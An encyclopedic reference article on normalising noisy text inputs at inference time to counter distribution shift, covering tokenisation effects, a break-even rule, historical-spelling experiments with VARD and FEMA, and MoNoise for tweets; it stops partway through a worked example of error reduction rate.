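# Normalising text inputs at inference time to handle distribution shift

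## What it means to normalise an input back to the training data

Text normalisation is the rewriting of text into a standard form before a program processes it. Search engines use it so that a query for "resume" also finds "résumé", and speech synthesisers use it to turn "$200" into words. It is also used to help language models and classifiers trained on edited prose, which tend to make more mistakes on text that was typed in a hurry or garbled by software. Normalisation at inference time, when the trained model is in use, changes the input text without changing the model.

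The invented message "meet me at the cafÃ© in nice tomorow" has three faults. The writer dropped a letter from "tomorrow" and used no capitals, and an encoding error turned "é" into "Ã©". UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, stores "é" as two bytes, and a program that expected one byte per character displayed them as two characters. A simple model might receive this message and look up every word in a fixed list drawn from newspapers.

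| | Text | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before | meet me at the cafÃ© in nice tomorow | meet, me, at, the, (unknown word), in, nice, (unknown word) |
| After | Meet me at the café in Nice tomorrow | Meet, me, at, the, café, in, Nice, tomorrow |

Without normalisation, the system loses two words. It recognises "nice", but only as the adjective, so when searching for place names it no longer has its best clue that the word means the French city.

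A normaliser g rewrites the input x before the task model f makes its prediction, so the prediction changes from f(x) to f(g(x)). Because f itself stays the same, one normaliser can be used with several task models. Van der Goot and van Noord (2017) give this as the main advantage of the approach in their paper on *MoNoise*, a normalisation system for social media text.

### The kind of shift a normaliser can undo

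Most machine learning assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same probability distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ, written as p_train ≠ p_test in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

That definition covers very different situations, and the usual way to separate them is to factor the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y into p(x) and p(y | x). Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, while the relation of input to label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social platforms that attract different posts, although a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either.

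Misspelled text fits this description fairly well. The string "tomorow" is rare in newspapers and common in chat, but it means the same in both. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes, and normalisation cannot help. A classifier that sorts news into "local" and "world" may need to label the same article differently when the newspaper moves to another city. Facts that go out of date raise a similar difficulty. To use the survey's example, a model trained before 2023 may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, and correcting the question's spelling will not change the answer to Inter Miami.

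Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, calls a shift "local" if transforming individual examples from the original distribution can produce the shifted data. Typing errors and character-level attacks are local shifts, but a move from parliamentary debates to film reviews is not. A normaliser is meant to reverse the transformation. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe their method as restoring inputs to the model's training distribution.

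"Restoring" slightly overstates what normalisation does in general. The repaired message about the café has newspaper spelling, but it is still a private arrangement between two people, shorter and more direct than news writing. Even perfect spelling repair will not recover any accuracy lost to differences in topic, genre or sentence structure.

### Two conditions for success

For f(g(x)) to do better than f(x), the input's deviation from the standard form must carry no information that the task needs, and g must be able to recover the standard form. If s(x) is the standard form of x, the first condition is p(y | x) = p(y | s(x)), and the second is that g(x) equals s(x) for most inputs. When both hold, the task model gives the answer it would have given on the clean text.

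Whether a deviation carries useful information depends on the task. The missing capital in the city name "nice" is no use to a place-name tagger, so restoring it can only help. But a habit of writing without capitals may be the best evidence for a program that guesses who wrote an anonymous message. Michel's sample of social media English, "#nlproc is actualy f\*ing hARD tbh", contains both an accidental misspelling and a partly censored swear word. Correcting the misspelling before translation is safe, but the asterisk in the swear word is a choice of tone that a good translation would probably keep.

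An experiment by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, shows both a benefit and a drawback of normalising inputs. They trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters each, which shared an architecture and training data sources but split text differently, and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions in clean and altered versions. Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles, reduced accuracy by an average of 53% relative to the clean versions. The model that used the text preparation of XGLM, a multilingual language model, lost only 11%, because that preparation includes NFKC, a Unicode standard form that replaces many decorative characters with plain ones. As a result, the model can no longer represent the decoration faithfully or generate it, but it doesn't need to do either to answer a question about the capital of France.

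Recovery is easy for some faults and impossible for others. The encoding error in "cafÃ©" can be reversed by rule as long as no program has dropped a byte, because the two wrong characters together still identify the right one. Lower-casing removes the distinction between "Nice" and "nice", which only context can then recover. Misspellings fall between these cases. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "aut", which could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". A normaliser that processes one word at a time must choose one, usually the more frequent, and will be wrong whenever the writer meant the other.

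There may also be no single standard form to recover. Van der Goot and van Noord discuss one corpus of tweets whose annotators expanded "lol" to "laughing out loud" and another whose annotators left it unchanged. In one study they cite, agreement between annotators on which words to change and what to change them to reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Annotators disagree mostly about whether to change a word. In another data set, when they agreed that a word needed changing, they chose the same replacement in 98.7% of cases.

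Jones and colleagues turned similar requirements into a formal objective. They write their system as g(α(x)), where the encoding function α processes the input x before the classifier g. An encoding has high stability if all the misspellings of a sentence get the same code, and high fidelity if different sentences get different codes. There is a tradeoff between the two. Giving every sentence the same code is perfectly stable but useless, while leaving every sentence unchanged keeps all the information but gives no protection against misspellings. They also use an example from arithmetic to show why no encoding suits every task. A program that tests whether a number is even can use the same code for 2 and 6, but a program that needs the remainder after division by 3 must keep them apart.

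Jones and colleagues train the classifier on the encoded text, so the codes can be arbitrary symbols. A normaliser placed in front of an unchanged task model, however, must output text of a kind that the model already handles well.

### How an odd spelling reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into units called tokens and replaces each with a number that selects a list of learned values, the token's embedding. How a misspelling affects the model depends a good deal on this step.

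A word-based model uses whole words as tokens, and any form that did not occur in its training data is out-of-vocabulary (OOV). All OOV words typically share one "unknown" token, so the model cannot distinguish "tomorow" from "cafÃ©". Current language models mostly use subword tokenisers, which represent common words as single tokens and split rare words into pieces. The most widespread method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). A typing error gets its own token only if it was frequent in that text. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which a tokeniser built on web text is more likely to contain than one built on edited text.

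A word that is not in the tokeniser's vocabulary is split into pieces. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows how this happens in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest piece that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remainder. "Nature" is one token, but the misspelling "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee", for "rather", becomes "rat" and "hee". These pieces are valid tokens with their own meanings, but their combined meanings are not that of the intended word. Other pieces have little meaning at all. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" with a third s splits into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that a model may have learned little about it.

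Capital letters have the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) ran variants of "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokeniser, changing only the capitals, the leading space and the adjoining punctuation, and counted 22 distinct tokens. A model has to learn separately that each of these sequences refers to the same fruit. Given enough data, it can learn this for common variants, but it is less likely to have learned it for unusual ones.

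Kumar and colleagues also measured how typos affect BERT's ratings of how similar two sentences are. They replaced a share of all characters with neighbours on the keyboard. The correlation between BERT's ratings and the reference ratings fell from 0.89 on clean text to 0.75 with 5% of characters replaced, and to 0.65 with 10%. These error rates are high, since at 5% more than a fifth of five-letter words contain an error. However, the errors were in the fine-tuning data as well as the test data, so BERT may have partly adapted to them. The test data still differed from the much larger body of text used in BERT's original training.

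Fragmentation explains only part of the harm that spelling errors do. *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models are robust to unusual tokenisations of correctly spelled text, which suggests that unusual splitting alone does limited harm and that the wrong letters matter too. An error can also do harm without fragmenting a word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, although both words were single tokens. A normaliser that only looks for unknown words would have missed this error.

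### Changing the model instead

In discussing how to handle unfamiliar text, Van der Goot and van Noord distinguish adapting the data to the model from adapting the model to the data, a contrast they take from the linguist and computer scientist Jacob Eisenstein. Normalisation adapts the data, unlike its main alternatives, which change the model.

Domain adaptation trains the model further on the new kind of text, or otherwise adjusts the model's representations to fit it. Human annotators or an existing model may label this text, or it may be unlabelled.

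Noise training adds artificial errors to the training text so that the task model learns to handle them itself. *BERTwich* (2023) uses this method for dialect and misspelled text, adding layers around BERT and fine-tuning on corrupted examples.

Test-time adaptation keeps updating a model's parameters based on the unlabelled inputs the model receives during use. Michel mentions an early form called dynamic evaluation, in which a language model keeps training on the text it is processing.

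Models that read characters or bytes avoid the fixed vocabulary, so one wrong letter changes only one or two units. The benefit varies with the kind of error. In the experiment of Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte model lost 4% of its accuracy (relative) on English spelling and grammar errors, against an average of 11%, but on a broader mix of English noise it lost 14%, against an average of 15%. Its sequences are also much longer, so training and running it take more compute. A more radical design reads the text as an image. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compared such a model, PIXEL, with BERT on sentiment classification. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's token sequences were about 30% longer than on clean text and it had lost 20.4% of its accuracy in relative terms, while PIXEL had lost 3.5%.

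All four require either access to the model or a new model. A normaliser requires neither, so it remains an option for someone who can only send text to a model that another company runs.

### A break-even rule

A normaliser can also do harm, because it sometimes changes words that were fine. This is over-normalisation, and since most words in most texts are fine, there are many opportunities for it. A rough rule shows how the benefit and the harm balance. It is this reference's own simplification, meant for tasks that score each word separately, such as tagging:

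net gain = p·r·D − (1 − p)·q·d

Here p is the share of words that deviate from the standard form, and r is the share of those that the normaliser restores correctly. D is the accuracy the task model gains on a restored word. The normaliser wrongly changes a share q of the remaining words, which make up 1 − p of the total, and the task model loses accuracy d on each wrongly changed word.

Suppose the normaliser restores 70% of deviant words (r = 0.7) and spoils 1% of ordinary ones (q = 0.01), and that a deviant or spoiled word lowers the chance of a correct tag by 30 points (D = d = 0.3). If 5% of the words are deviant, the gain is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 1.05 points, and the loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.29 points, for a net gain of roughly 0.8 points. If only 1% of the words are deviant, the gain falls to 0.21 points and the loss is 0.30, so the normaliser makes the system worse by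 about 0.1 points.

Setting the net gain to zero gives the break-even point:

p / (1 − p) = (q·d) / (r·D)

With the numbers above it lies near p = 1.4%. When D and d are equal they cancel, and only the ratio of q to r counts. A more careless normaliser needs much noisier text to be worth having:

| Share of deviant words (p) | Net gain if q = 1% | Net gain if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 points | −1.3 points |
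| 5% | +0.8 points | −0.4 points |
| 11.6% | +2.2 points | +1.1 points |
| Break-even | p ≈ 1.4% | p ≈ 6.7% |

Van der Goot and van Noord list four collections of mostly social media text, three English and one Dutch, that suggest realistic values of p. Annotators changed between 4.8% (in the Dutch collection) and 11.6% of the words. Under these assumptions, a normaliser with q = 1% would help on all four collections, but one with q = 5% would do harm on the Dutch one.

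The rule leaves out several things. For example, it treats every deviant word that the normaliser fails to restore as no worse than before, but the normaliser will have changed some of them into a different, wrong word. Changing "aut" to "at" when the writer meant "aunt" replaces an obvious misspelling with a real word that is wrong, which may mislead the task model more than the misspelling did.

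D also varies, especially when the task concerns a whole sentence. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports BERT's accuracy on sentiment classification after a single typing error per sentence. Accuracy fell from 92.9% on clean text to 91.7% when the error was in the least informative word, 86.1% when it was in a randomly chosen word, and 69.0% when it was in the most informative word. A normaliser could therefore restore most of the deviant words in a text and gain very little accuracy if it missed the words that the answer depended on.

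The gain from normalising a word also depends on its neighbours. The tweet "it could b sumthn else", from one of the four collections, contains two adjacent non-standard words, and a normaliser would have to use each as context for guessing the other. Repairing one makes the other easier to repair and easier for the task model to interpret, so the total gain can be larger than the sum of the gains from repairing each word alone. A wrong change can likewise make the surrounding words harder to repair and interpret.

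## Spelling normalisation and domain adaptation on Early Modern English

English spelling became mostly uniform only around 1700. Earlier writers and printers spelled the same word in many ways, so their texts often contain forms that are absent from the modern newspapers a program was trained on. Yang and Eisenstein (2016), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Historical English*, compared normalisation with domain adaptation on such text. They tested each method on the same tagger and the same two million words, then combined the two methods.

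A part-of-speech tagger labels every word with its grammatical class, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The tagger here was trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of tagged *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. It was tested on the Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English, which contains letters, plays, fiction, Bible translations and other writing from 1500 to 1710. In this corpus, 23.0% of the words do not occur in the tagger's training data, compared with 9.2% in a companion corpus that covers the same genres from 1700 to 1914.

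The tagger is a support vector machine that classifies each word separately. Its features are the word itself, the neighbouring words, the first and last few letters, and whether the word contains a capital, digit or hyphen. The ending and neighbours of an unfamiliar word often indicate its part of speech. When Yang and Eisenstein removed the suffix features, accuracy on OOV words fell from 49.0% to 38.1%, and removing the neighbouring words had almost the same effect. Old spelling makes both clues less reliable because it affects endings and neighbouring words too.

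### How VARD chooses a modern spelling

The experiment used the normaliser VARD 2, whose methods come from spell checkers. UCREL, the Lancaster University research centre that distributes the program, says VARD 2 is designed for Early Modern English but that users can add a dictionary and rules for other languages.

VARD first looks up each word in a list of modern spellings and leaves it alone if it is there. This protects most ordinary words, but it also means that "bee", a common old spelling of "be", passes as an insect. For a word that is not on the list, VARD gathers possible replacements in four ways:

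- It consults a hand-made list of old variants and their modern forms.
- It applies letter-replacement rules, such as "u" for "v", which turns "vnto" into "unto".
- It compares words by a modified form of Soundex, a code that groups words that sound alike.
- It measures edit distance, the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or substitute.

It combines this evidence into a score for each candidate. A person can then pick from the ranked list, or VARD can work automatically and accept the best candidate if its score reaches a threshold. A low threshold catches more variants but lets through more wrong changes. Yang and Eisenstein followed an earlier parsing study in setting it at 50%, and VARD changed 236,298 of the corpus's 1,961,157 tokens, or 12%. Their example shows what it did to one sentence:

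| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | and drewe vnto hym all ryottours & wylde dysposed persones |
| After VARD | and drew unto him all ryottours & wild disposed persons |

VARD corrected six words and missed "ryottours". Standard Soundex gives "ryottours" and "rioters" the same code, but the spellings are four edits apart, which may have kept the score below the threshold.

### How FEMA learns from unlabelled text

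FEMA (Feature Embeddings for domain Adaptation) changes how the tagger represents the old text. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Feature Embeddings* (Yang and Eisenstein, 2014) introduced it for tagging web text, where it raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 points over an unadapted tagger.

The tagger's features fall into groups called templates, such as "previous word" or "last two letters", and for any given word exactly one feature in each template is active. For "hym" in the sentence above, the active features include "previous word = vnto", "current word = hym" and "last two letters = ym". FEMA learns an embedding for each feature by training it to predict the active features in the other templates. For one word and T templates, training maximises

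ℓ = (1/T) Σₜ Σₜ′≠ₜ [ log σ(uₜ · vₜ′) + k · E log σ(−uₜ · vᵢ) ]

Here uₜ is the embedding of the active feature in template t, and vₜ′ is a second, prediction-only embedding of the active feature in template t′. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term grows when features that occur together have embeddings that point the same way. The second term penalises similarity to features i drawn at random from template t′, where k is the number of draws (15 in this experiment) and E is the average over them.

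None of this requires labels, so FEMA can train on the news articles and the old texts together. "Hym" and "him" follow many of the same verbs and prepositions, so their embeddings should become similar. FEMA uses the tanh function to limit each embedding value to between −1 and 1, then adds the embeddings to the tagger's original features. The tagger trains again on the labelled news, and some of what it learns about "him" now carries over to "hym". The full version also uses each text's corpus and genre, which added about 0.15 points.

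FEMA requires retraining the tagger and collecting historical text in advance. Yang and Eisenstein gave it the whole historical corpus, including the test sentences without their labels. VARD requires neither, but it depends on word lists and rules that people wrote for Early Modern English.

### Accuracy with each method and with both

Yang and Eisenstein also tested three other ways of adapting the tagger. Structural correspondence learning (SCL) uses features common in both kinds of text to link features across them, while Brown clusters and word2vec group words that appear in similar contexts.

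| Tagger | Original spelling | After VARD |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 74.15% | 76.73% |
| With SCL | 75.89% | 77.61% |
| With Brown clusters | 76.04% | 77.65% |
| With word2vec | 75.85% | 77.76% |
| With FEMA | 77.92% | 79.05% |

VARD alone gained 2.58 points, more than SCL, Brown clusters or word2vec. Only FEMA gained more, with 3.77 points. Combining VARD and FEMA gave the largest gain, 4.90 points.

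Most of VARD's gain comes from turning unknown words into known ones. Multiplying the share of each kind of word by the tagger's accuracy on it gives back the totals:

| | Known words | OOV words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before VARD | 77.0% × 81.68% = 62.89 | 23.0% × 48.96% = 11.26 | 74.15 |
| After VARD | 86.5% × 81.2% = 70.24 | 13.5% × 48.1% = 6.49 | 76.73 |

VARD moved 9.5% of all words from the second column to the first, where the tagger is about 33 points more accurate. That alone would have raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points, but small drops in accuracy within each column reduced the gain by about 0.5 points.

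Yang and Eisenstein link the fall in accuracy on known words to VARD's mistakes, and suggest that the words still unknown after normalisation are hard for both VARD and the tagger. But normalisation also changed which words were in each group. If the tagger's accuracy was unchanged on the words that stayed in the same group, then its accuracy on the words that moved rose from about 50% to 77%. That is a gain of about 27 points per restored word, close to the 30 assumed in the break-even example.

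By the authors' count, VARD's changes corrected the tags of 60,928 words. The net gain of 2.58 points amounts to only about 50,600 words, so the changes must also have made roughly 10,300 correct tags wrong, about one for every six they corrected.

FEMA corrected 60% of the errors that VARD corrected, while VARD corrected 38% of the errors that FEMA corrected. Yang and Eisenstein attribute this overlap to both methods using word beginnings, word endings and nearby words. The percentages imply that FEMA fixed about 96,000 tags and spoiled about 22,000, so adapting the model also introduces errors, much as over-normalisation does.

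They call the two methods "largely complementary", which slightly overstates what VARD adds. Normalisation adds 1.13 points when the tagger already uses FEMA, less than half of what it adds to the unadapted tagger. FEMA keeps a larger share of its gain, adding 2.32 points after VARD has run and 3.77 without it.

### Errors that modern spelling leaves in place

More than half of the unadapted tagger's errors were on words that appeared in its training data. FEMA raised accuracy on these words only from 81.7% to 82.3%, and VARD did not raise it.

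Many of these errors come from concept shift, because the two corpora's annotators tagged some of the same words differently. The Penn Treebank uses 45 tags and the historical corpus 83, and Yang and Eisenstein used fixed rules to convert the historical tags to Treebank tags. The historical annotators distinguished "to" before a verb from "to" as a preposition, but in the Treebank the word has its own tag in over 99.9% of cases. The conversion rules turn "all", "any" and "every" into adjectives, but they are tagged as determiners in the Treebank. Changing that one rule raised the baseline by 0.78 points, almost a third of the gain from VARD, which changed 236,298 words.

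A second experiment avoided the problem by training the tagger on the historical corpus's texts from 1640–1710. Without adaptation, it tagged texts from 1570–1639 with 93.6% accuracy and texts from 1500–1569 with 87.6%. FEMA raised these figures to 95.2% and 91.6%. The news-trained tagger's low scores were therefore only partly due to the age of the texts, which also differed in genre from its training data. Yang and Eisenstein report no VARD results for this setting, where the effect of spelling would have been easier to isolate.

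A spelling tool also cannot correct for changes in grammar and meaning. The normalised sentence about the rioters still contains "drew unto" and "wild disposed", which are rare in newspapers in any spelling. The tagger often took "quoth" for a noun and "thy" for an adjective, and neither word has a modern spelling to restore. Other words have kept their spelling but changed their sense, as "presently" did when it moved from "at once" to "soon". That change does not affect tagging, since the word is an adverb in both senses, but it could mislead a translator. VARD's developers, Baron and Rayson, do not claim that it solves these problems, and in *VARD 2* they list shifts in grammar as well as vocabulary among the reasons modern taggers become inaccurate on old text.

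### The same corpus with BERT

Han and Eisenstein (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, used BERT instead of the support vector machine on this corpus. To make their adapted version, AdaptaBERT, they first hid 15% of the words in a mixture of unlabelled old and modern text and trained BERT to guess them, which took 12 hours on one graphics card. They then trained it on the labelled news articles to tag words, as they would have done without adaptation.

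| Tagger | All words | Known words | OOV words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA | 77.9% | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| BERT without adaptation | 78.4% | 84.4% | 58.4% |
| AdaptaBERT | 82.3% | 84.7% | 74.5% |

The BERT results come from a random quarter of the documents and the FEMA results from the whole corpus, so small differences between them mean little. BERT without adaptation did about as well as the older tagger with FEMA, and slightly worse than that tagger with both FEMA and VARD (79.05%). AdaptaBERT beat the tagger with both by about three points. Almost all of its advantage over unadapted BERT was on OOV words, which are the words a normaliser is meant to help with.

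Han and Eisenstein did not try normalising the text for BERT. They leave open whether it is still necessary, and their error analysis gives reasons on both sides. The silent "e" at the end of many old words generally caused no errors, perhaps because BERT's tokeniser splits it off as a separate piece. But "v" for "u" and "y" for "i" were common sources of error in the models without adaptation, and VARD has rules for such letter swaps. AdaptaBERT's unlabelled training text contained 82.2% of the OOV tokens in the test documents, so a normaliser would probably be most useful for the rest.

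The grammar remained a problem. One BERT-based tagger got "thee" wrong in 216 of 272 cases. Training on labelled historical text helps far more than using unlabelled text or respelling. On a simplified tag set, AdaptaBERT reached 89.8%, while BERT trained on labelled documents from the historical corpus reached 98.8%. However, that training lowered BERT's score on modern news from 98.2% to 92.4%, a drop AdaptaBERT avoided. Kulick and Ryant (2020), in *Parsing Early Modern English for Linguistic Search*, also trained on the labelled corpus. They gave their tagger and parser word representations from ELMo, a forerunner of BERT, trained on a billion words of similar text.

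### Better normalisers

VARD left many old spellings in place, so better normalisation might close part of its gap with FEMA. The companion corpus, in which most texts have modern spelling, allows a rough estimate of how much. Its OOV rate is 9.2%. If a perfect normaliser lowered the older corpus's rate from 13.5% to 9.2%, and accuracy on the restored words again rose by 27 points, the unadapted tagger would gain another 1.2 points and reach about 77.9%. FEMA reached the same figure without changing any spelling. The estimate ignores the improvement in tagging words next to a restored one, and it optimistically assumes that the older texts contain no more obsolete words than the later ones.

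In *A Large-Scale Comparison of Historical Text Normalization Systems*, Bollmann (2019) measured how often systems produced the correct modern form of a word, using ten data sets in eight languages. In the English data set, which consists of letters from 1386 to 1698, 75.3% of the words needed no change, compared with 17.5% in the Hungarian texts.

The most accurate systems treat normalisation as character-by-character translation. A statistical system of this kind reached 95.2% accuracy on English and 91.7% on Hungarian, and neural versions came close. Neither kind uses the surrounding words to decide whether "ther" stands for "their" or "there", but ignoring context loses little accuracy, because always choosing the most frequent modern form of each old spelling would give 98.6% on the English letters.

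For words in the normaliser's training data, no method beat a plain lookup table, which got 97.5% right on English. The table cannot handle new words, and the translation system got 71.8% of those right. Bollmann used the table for seen words and the translation system for the rest, which raised English accuracy to 95.5%. With only 100 annotated words for training, Norma, a tool that combines a lookup table with rules and edit distance, raised English accuracy from 75.5% to over 83%.

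When these systems fail, they can do more harm than leaving the old spelling unchanged. Bollmann compared the wrong outputs with the correct words and found that the lookup table's errors were often the closest, although it leaves unfamiliar words as they are. On English, fewer than one in ten wrong outputs had the right stem. He did not run a tagger on the results, so his figures do not show how much the improved spelling would help a later task.

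### Large language models on old spelling

Pretrained language models did not at first outperform older translation systems. Domingo and Casacuberta (2025), in *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned mT5 and mBART, two multilingual models much smaller than current chatbots, on Spanish from the time of Cervantes and on Slovene in an old alphabet. With 48,000 training sentences from *Don Quixote*, the new models and the older systems did about equally well. On the Slovene collection, which had only 3,600 training sentences, character-based statistical translation cut the share of wrong characters from 21.7% to 2.4%, while mBART cut it to 9.8% and mT5 raised it to 48.9%.

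One example shows how a normaliser could mislead a tagger. In "Salid fuera" ("Come out"), the verb is already in its modern form, but three of the four systems, including the statistical one, changed it to "Salí" ("I went out"), turning a command into a statement about the past. On a sentence from *Don Quixote*, both language models modernised all the old letters but dropped the end of the sentence.

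Larger models that follow written instructions have since done much better, without being trained specifically on old spelling. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, gave models 7,489 tokens of English from 1500 to 1650, each with its context, source details and a set of rules. The models had to modernise the spelling but keep old grammar such as "hath". About 74% of the tokens needed no change. Accuracy was generally above 97%, and the best model, GLM-5.2, reached 97.98%. Bollmann's best English result was 95.5% after almost 148,000 words of training, though on different texts and without punctuation or capitals. Some of the printed works are probably also online in modern spelling, which may have helped the language models.

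Some of GLM-5.2's remaining errors were over-normalisation. For example, it changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter", although the rules were to leave proper names alone. Other supposed errors were matters of opinion, an objection Eisenstein had raised in 2013 about normalising tweets. The reference answers changed "oft" to "often", although "oft" is also an English word. "Gayle" could become "gaol" or "jail".

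The same benchmark suggests that a tagger based on a large language model may not need normalised text. Tichý and colleagues had models tag 15 letters from 1690 to 1784 in their original spelling, using the detailed CLAWS7 tag set. The best model reached about 97% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for the conventional CLAWS tagger on the same letters. In an earlier project on the larger collection that includes these letters, Saario, Säily and colleagues (2021) normalised the spelling before running CLAWS, and reported 94.5% accuracy in *The burden of legacy*.

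The difference between CLAWS and the language models was greatest where the spelling was furthest from the standard. On a letter by a lower-class woman, CLAWS got 77.4% of the tags right and the best language model got 96.3%. Tichý and colleagues did not test whether normalising the letters first would have helped the language models too, but on that letter it could have corrected at most the 3.7% of tags that the best model got wrong.

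## Word-by-word normalisation of tweets

Language tools built for newspaper text do much worse on social media. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, collected results for the tools of that time. The Stanford part-of-speech tagger was 97% accurate on the *Wall Street Journal* but only 85% accurate on Twitter. The Stanford name recogniser, which finds the names of people, places and organisations, fell from 86 to 44 in F-measure (also called F1), where 100 is perfect. F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it finds). The scores of four parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, also fell by double digits.

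Eisenstein also measured the shift in vocabulary by counting pairs of neighbouring words. In a sample of tweets from June 2011, 63.9% of the word pairs never occurred in the Penn Treebank, the news collection used to train the tagger in the historical experiments. When he compared two samples of tweets from the same month, 27.8% of the word pairs in one never occurred in the other.

Most work on normalising tweets is lexical normalisation, which handles one word at a time, as VARD does with old spelling. Some data sets also let one word become several, so that "alot" turns into "a lot", but a lexical normaliser never reorders words or supplies missing ones. It can turn Shaquille O'Neal's "dats why pluto is pluto" into standard English, but it can't add the missing subject to Senator Charles Grassley's "Work on farm Fri". A language model that rewrites whole messages could.

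### How MoNoise chooses a replacement

MoNoise, the system by van der Goot and van Noord, first gathers possible replacements for each word and then ranks them. The tweet "mostt social ppl r troublesome" shows how this works. The candidates come from six sources:

| Source | What it suggests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | The word as typed | r → r |
| Word embeddings | The 40 words used in the most similar contexts, learned from 760 million tweets | r → are, rnt; troublesome → bothersome |
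| Aspell, a spell checker | Words with similar letters or sounds | r → RI |
| Lookup list | Every replacement that annotators made for this word in the training data | r → are, rest |
| Word completion | Dictionary words that begin with the typed letters | social → socially |
| Splitting | Two dictionary words that together make up the typed one | troublesome → trouble some |

The sources make up for each other's weaknesses. "Ppl" is three letters short of "people", a large difference for a spell checker, but people use both forms in the same contexts, so their embeddings are similar. Embeddings also group words that are only related in meaning, which is why "bothersome" is on the list for a word that needs no change. On one English collection, LexNorm2015, MoNoise gathered about 74 candidates per word with its normal spell-checker setting, and the right answer was among them for 99.5% of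 words, so nearly all of the difficulty is in ranking the candidates.

MoNoise ranks the candidates using a set of features. Some come from the source that suggested the candidate, such as its distance from the typed word in the embeddings or in Aspell, and how often annotators made the same replacement. Others measure how common the candidate is in tweets and in Wikipedia, both alone and next to the words on either side. Another records whether the candidate contains the typed letters in the same order, as "people" contains the letters of "ppl", which is a good sign that the typed word is an abbreviation.

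A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that each candidate is correct. Van der Goot and van Noord chose it because different kinds of deviation need different evidence, and different trees can specialise in different cases. For example, spelling distance is useful evidence for correcting "mostt" to "most", but it would count against correcting "ppl" to "people".

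MoNoise ranks the original word alongside the other candidates and keeps it if it ranks first. Unlike VARD, it therefore doesn't need a dictionary to decide which words to examine, and it can correct "were" to "where" although both are real words. Van der Goot (2019) gives another reason for the design in *Normalization and parsing algorithms for uncertain input*. If a separate step first decided which words were wrong, the ranking could not undo that step's mistakes.

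He illustrates the ranking with the start of another tweet, "lmao kause I kan":

| Typed | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| lmao | lmao (0.88) | lol (0.01) | lam (0.01) |
| kause | cause (0.53) | kause (0.11) | because (0.04) |
| I | I (0.63) | I'm (0.29) | IA (0.01) |
| kan | kan (0.43) | can (0.27) | kangaroo (0.01) |

The output is "lmao cause I kan" because MoNoise ranked "can" below the original word. This is a typical error. On one set of English tweets, MoNoise's first choice was right for 95.6% of all words, and one of its first two was right for 98.6%. Van der Goot and van Noord found that many of the errors were confusions with the original word. MoNoise usually identified the replacement correctly but chose wrongly between it and the original.

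### Gains in tagging and parsing

Better spelling is useful here only if it helps the task model. Van der Goot reports that the Berkeley parser scores about 90% on news but 68% on a small social media corpus. Van der Goot and van Noord put MoNoise in front of the same parser and tested it on a collection of parsed tweets. Normalisation raised the F1 score by 0.68 points. When they let the parser choose among several candidates for each word, the gain was 1.26 points.

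If the two experiments are comparable, normalisation closed about 3% of the gap between news and tweets, or 6% with several candidates. The tweets in the parsing test were less noisy than those in the normalisation data sets, so there was less to repair. But much of the gap probably comes from things a lexical normaliser doesn't change, such as missing words and sentence structures that are rare in newspapers.

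They also tested Bilty, a neural tagger already partly adapted to Twitter. It used the embeddings learned from 760 million tweets, and it read words letter by letter as well as whole. Adding MoNoise still helped a little, raising accuracy from 88.53% to 89.63% on one test set and from 90.02% to 90.25% on another. The larger gain is close to the 1.13 points that VARD added to a tagger already adapted to historical text with FEMA.

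### Error reduction rate

A normaliser's accuracy over all words is hard to interpret, because most words need no change. A program that does nothing would already score about 92% on the English data in one recent benchmark. Van der Goot therefore proposed the error reduction rate (ERR):

ERR = (TP − FP) / (TP + FN)

True positives (TP) are words that needed changing and that the normaliser changed correctly. False positives (FP) are words it changed but should have left alone. False negatives (FN) are the remaining words that needed changing, so the denominator is the number of words that needed changing. A perfect normaliser scores 100%, and one that does nothing scores 0%.

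The score is negative when a normaliser spoils more words than it repairs. Suppose it corrects 60% of the words that need changing and spoils 2% of the others:

| | Informal tweets | Mostly standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Words that need changing | 100 | 15 |
| Changed correctly | 60 | 9 |
| Ordinary words spoiled | 18 | 20 |
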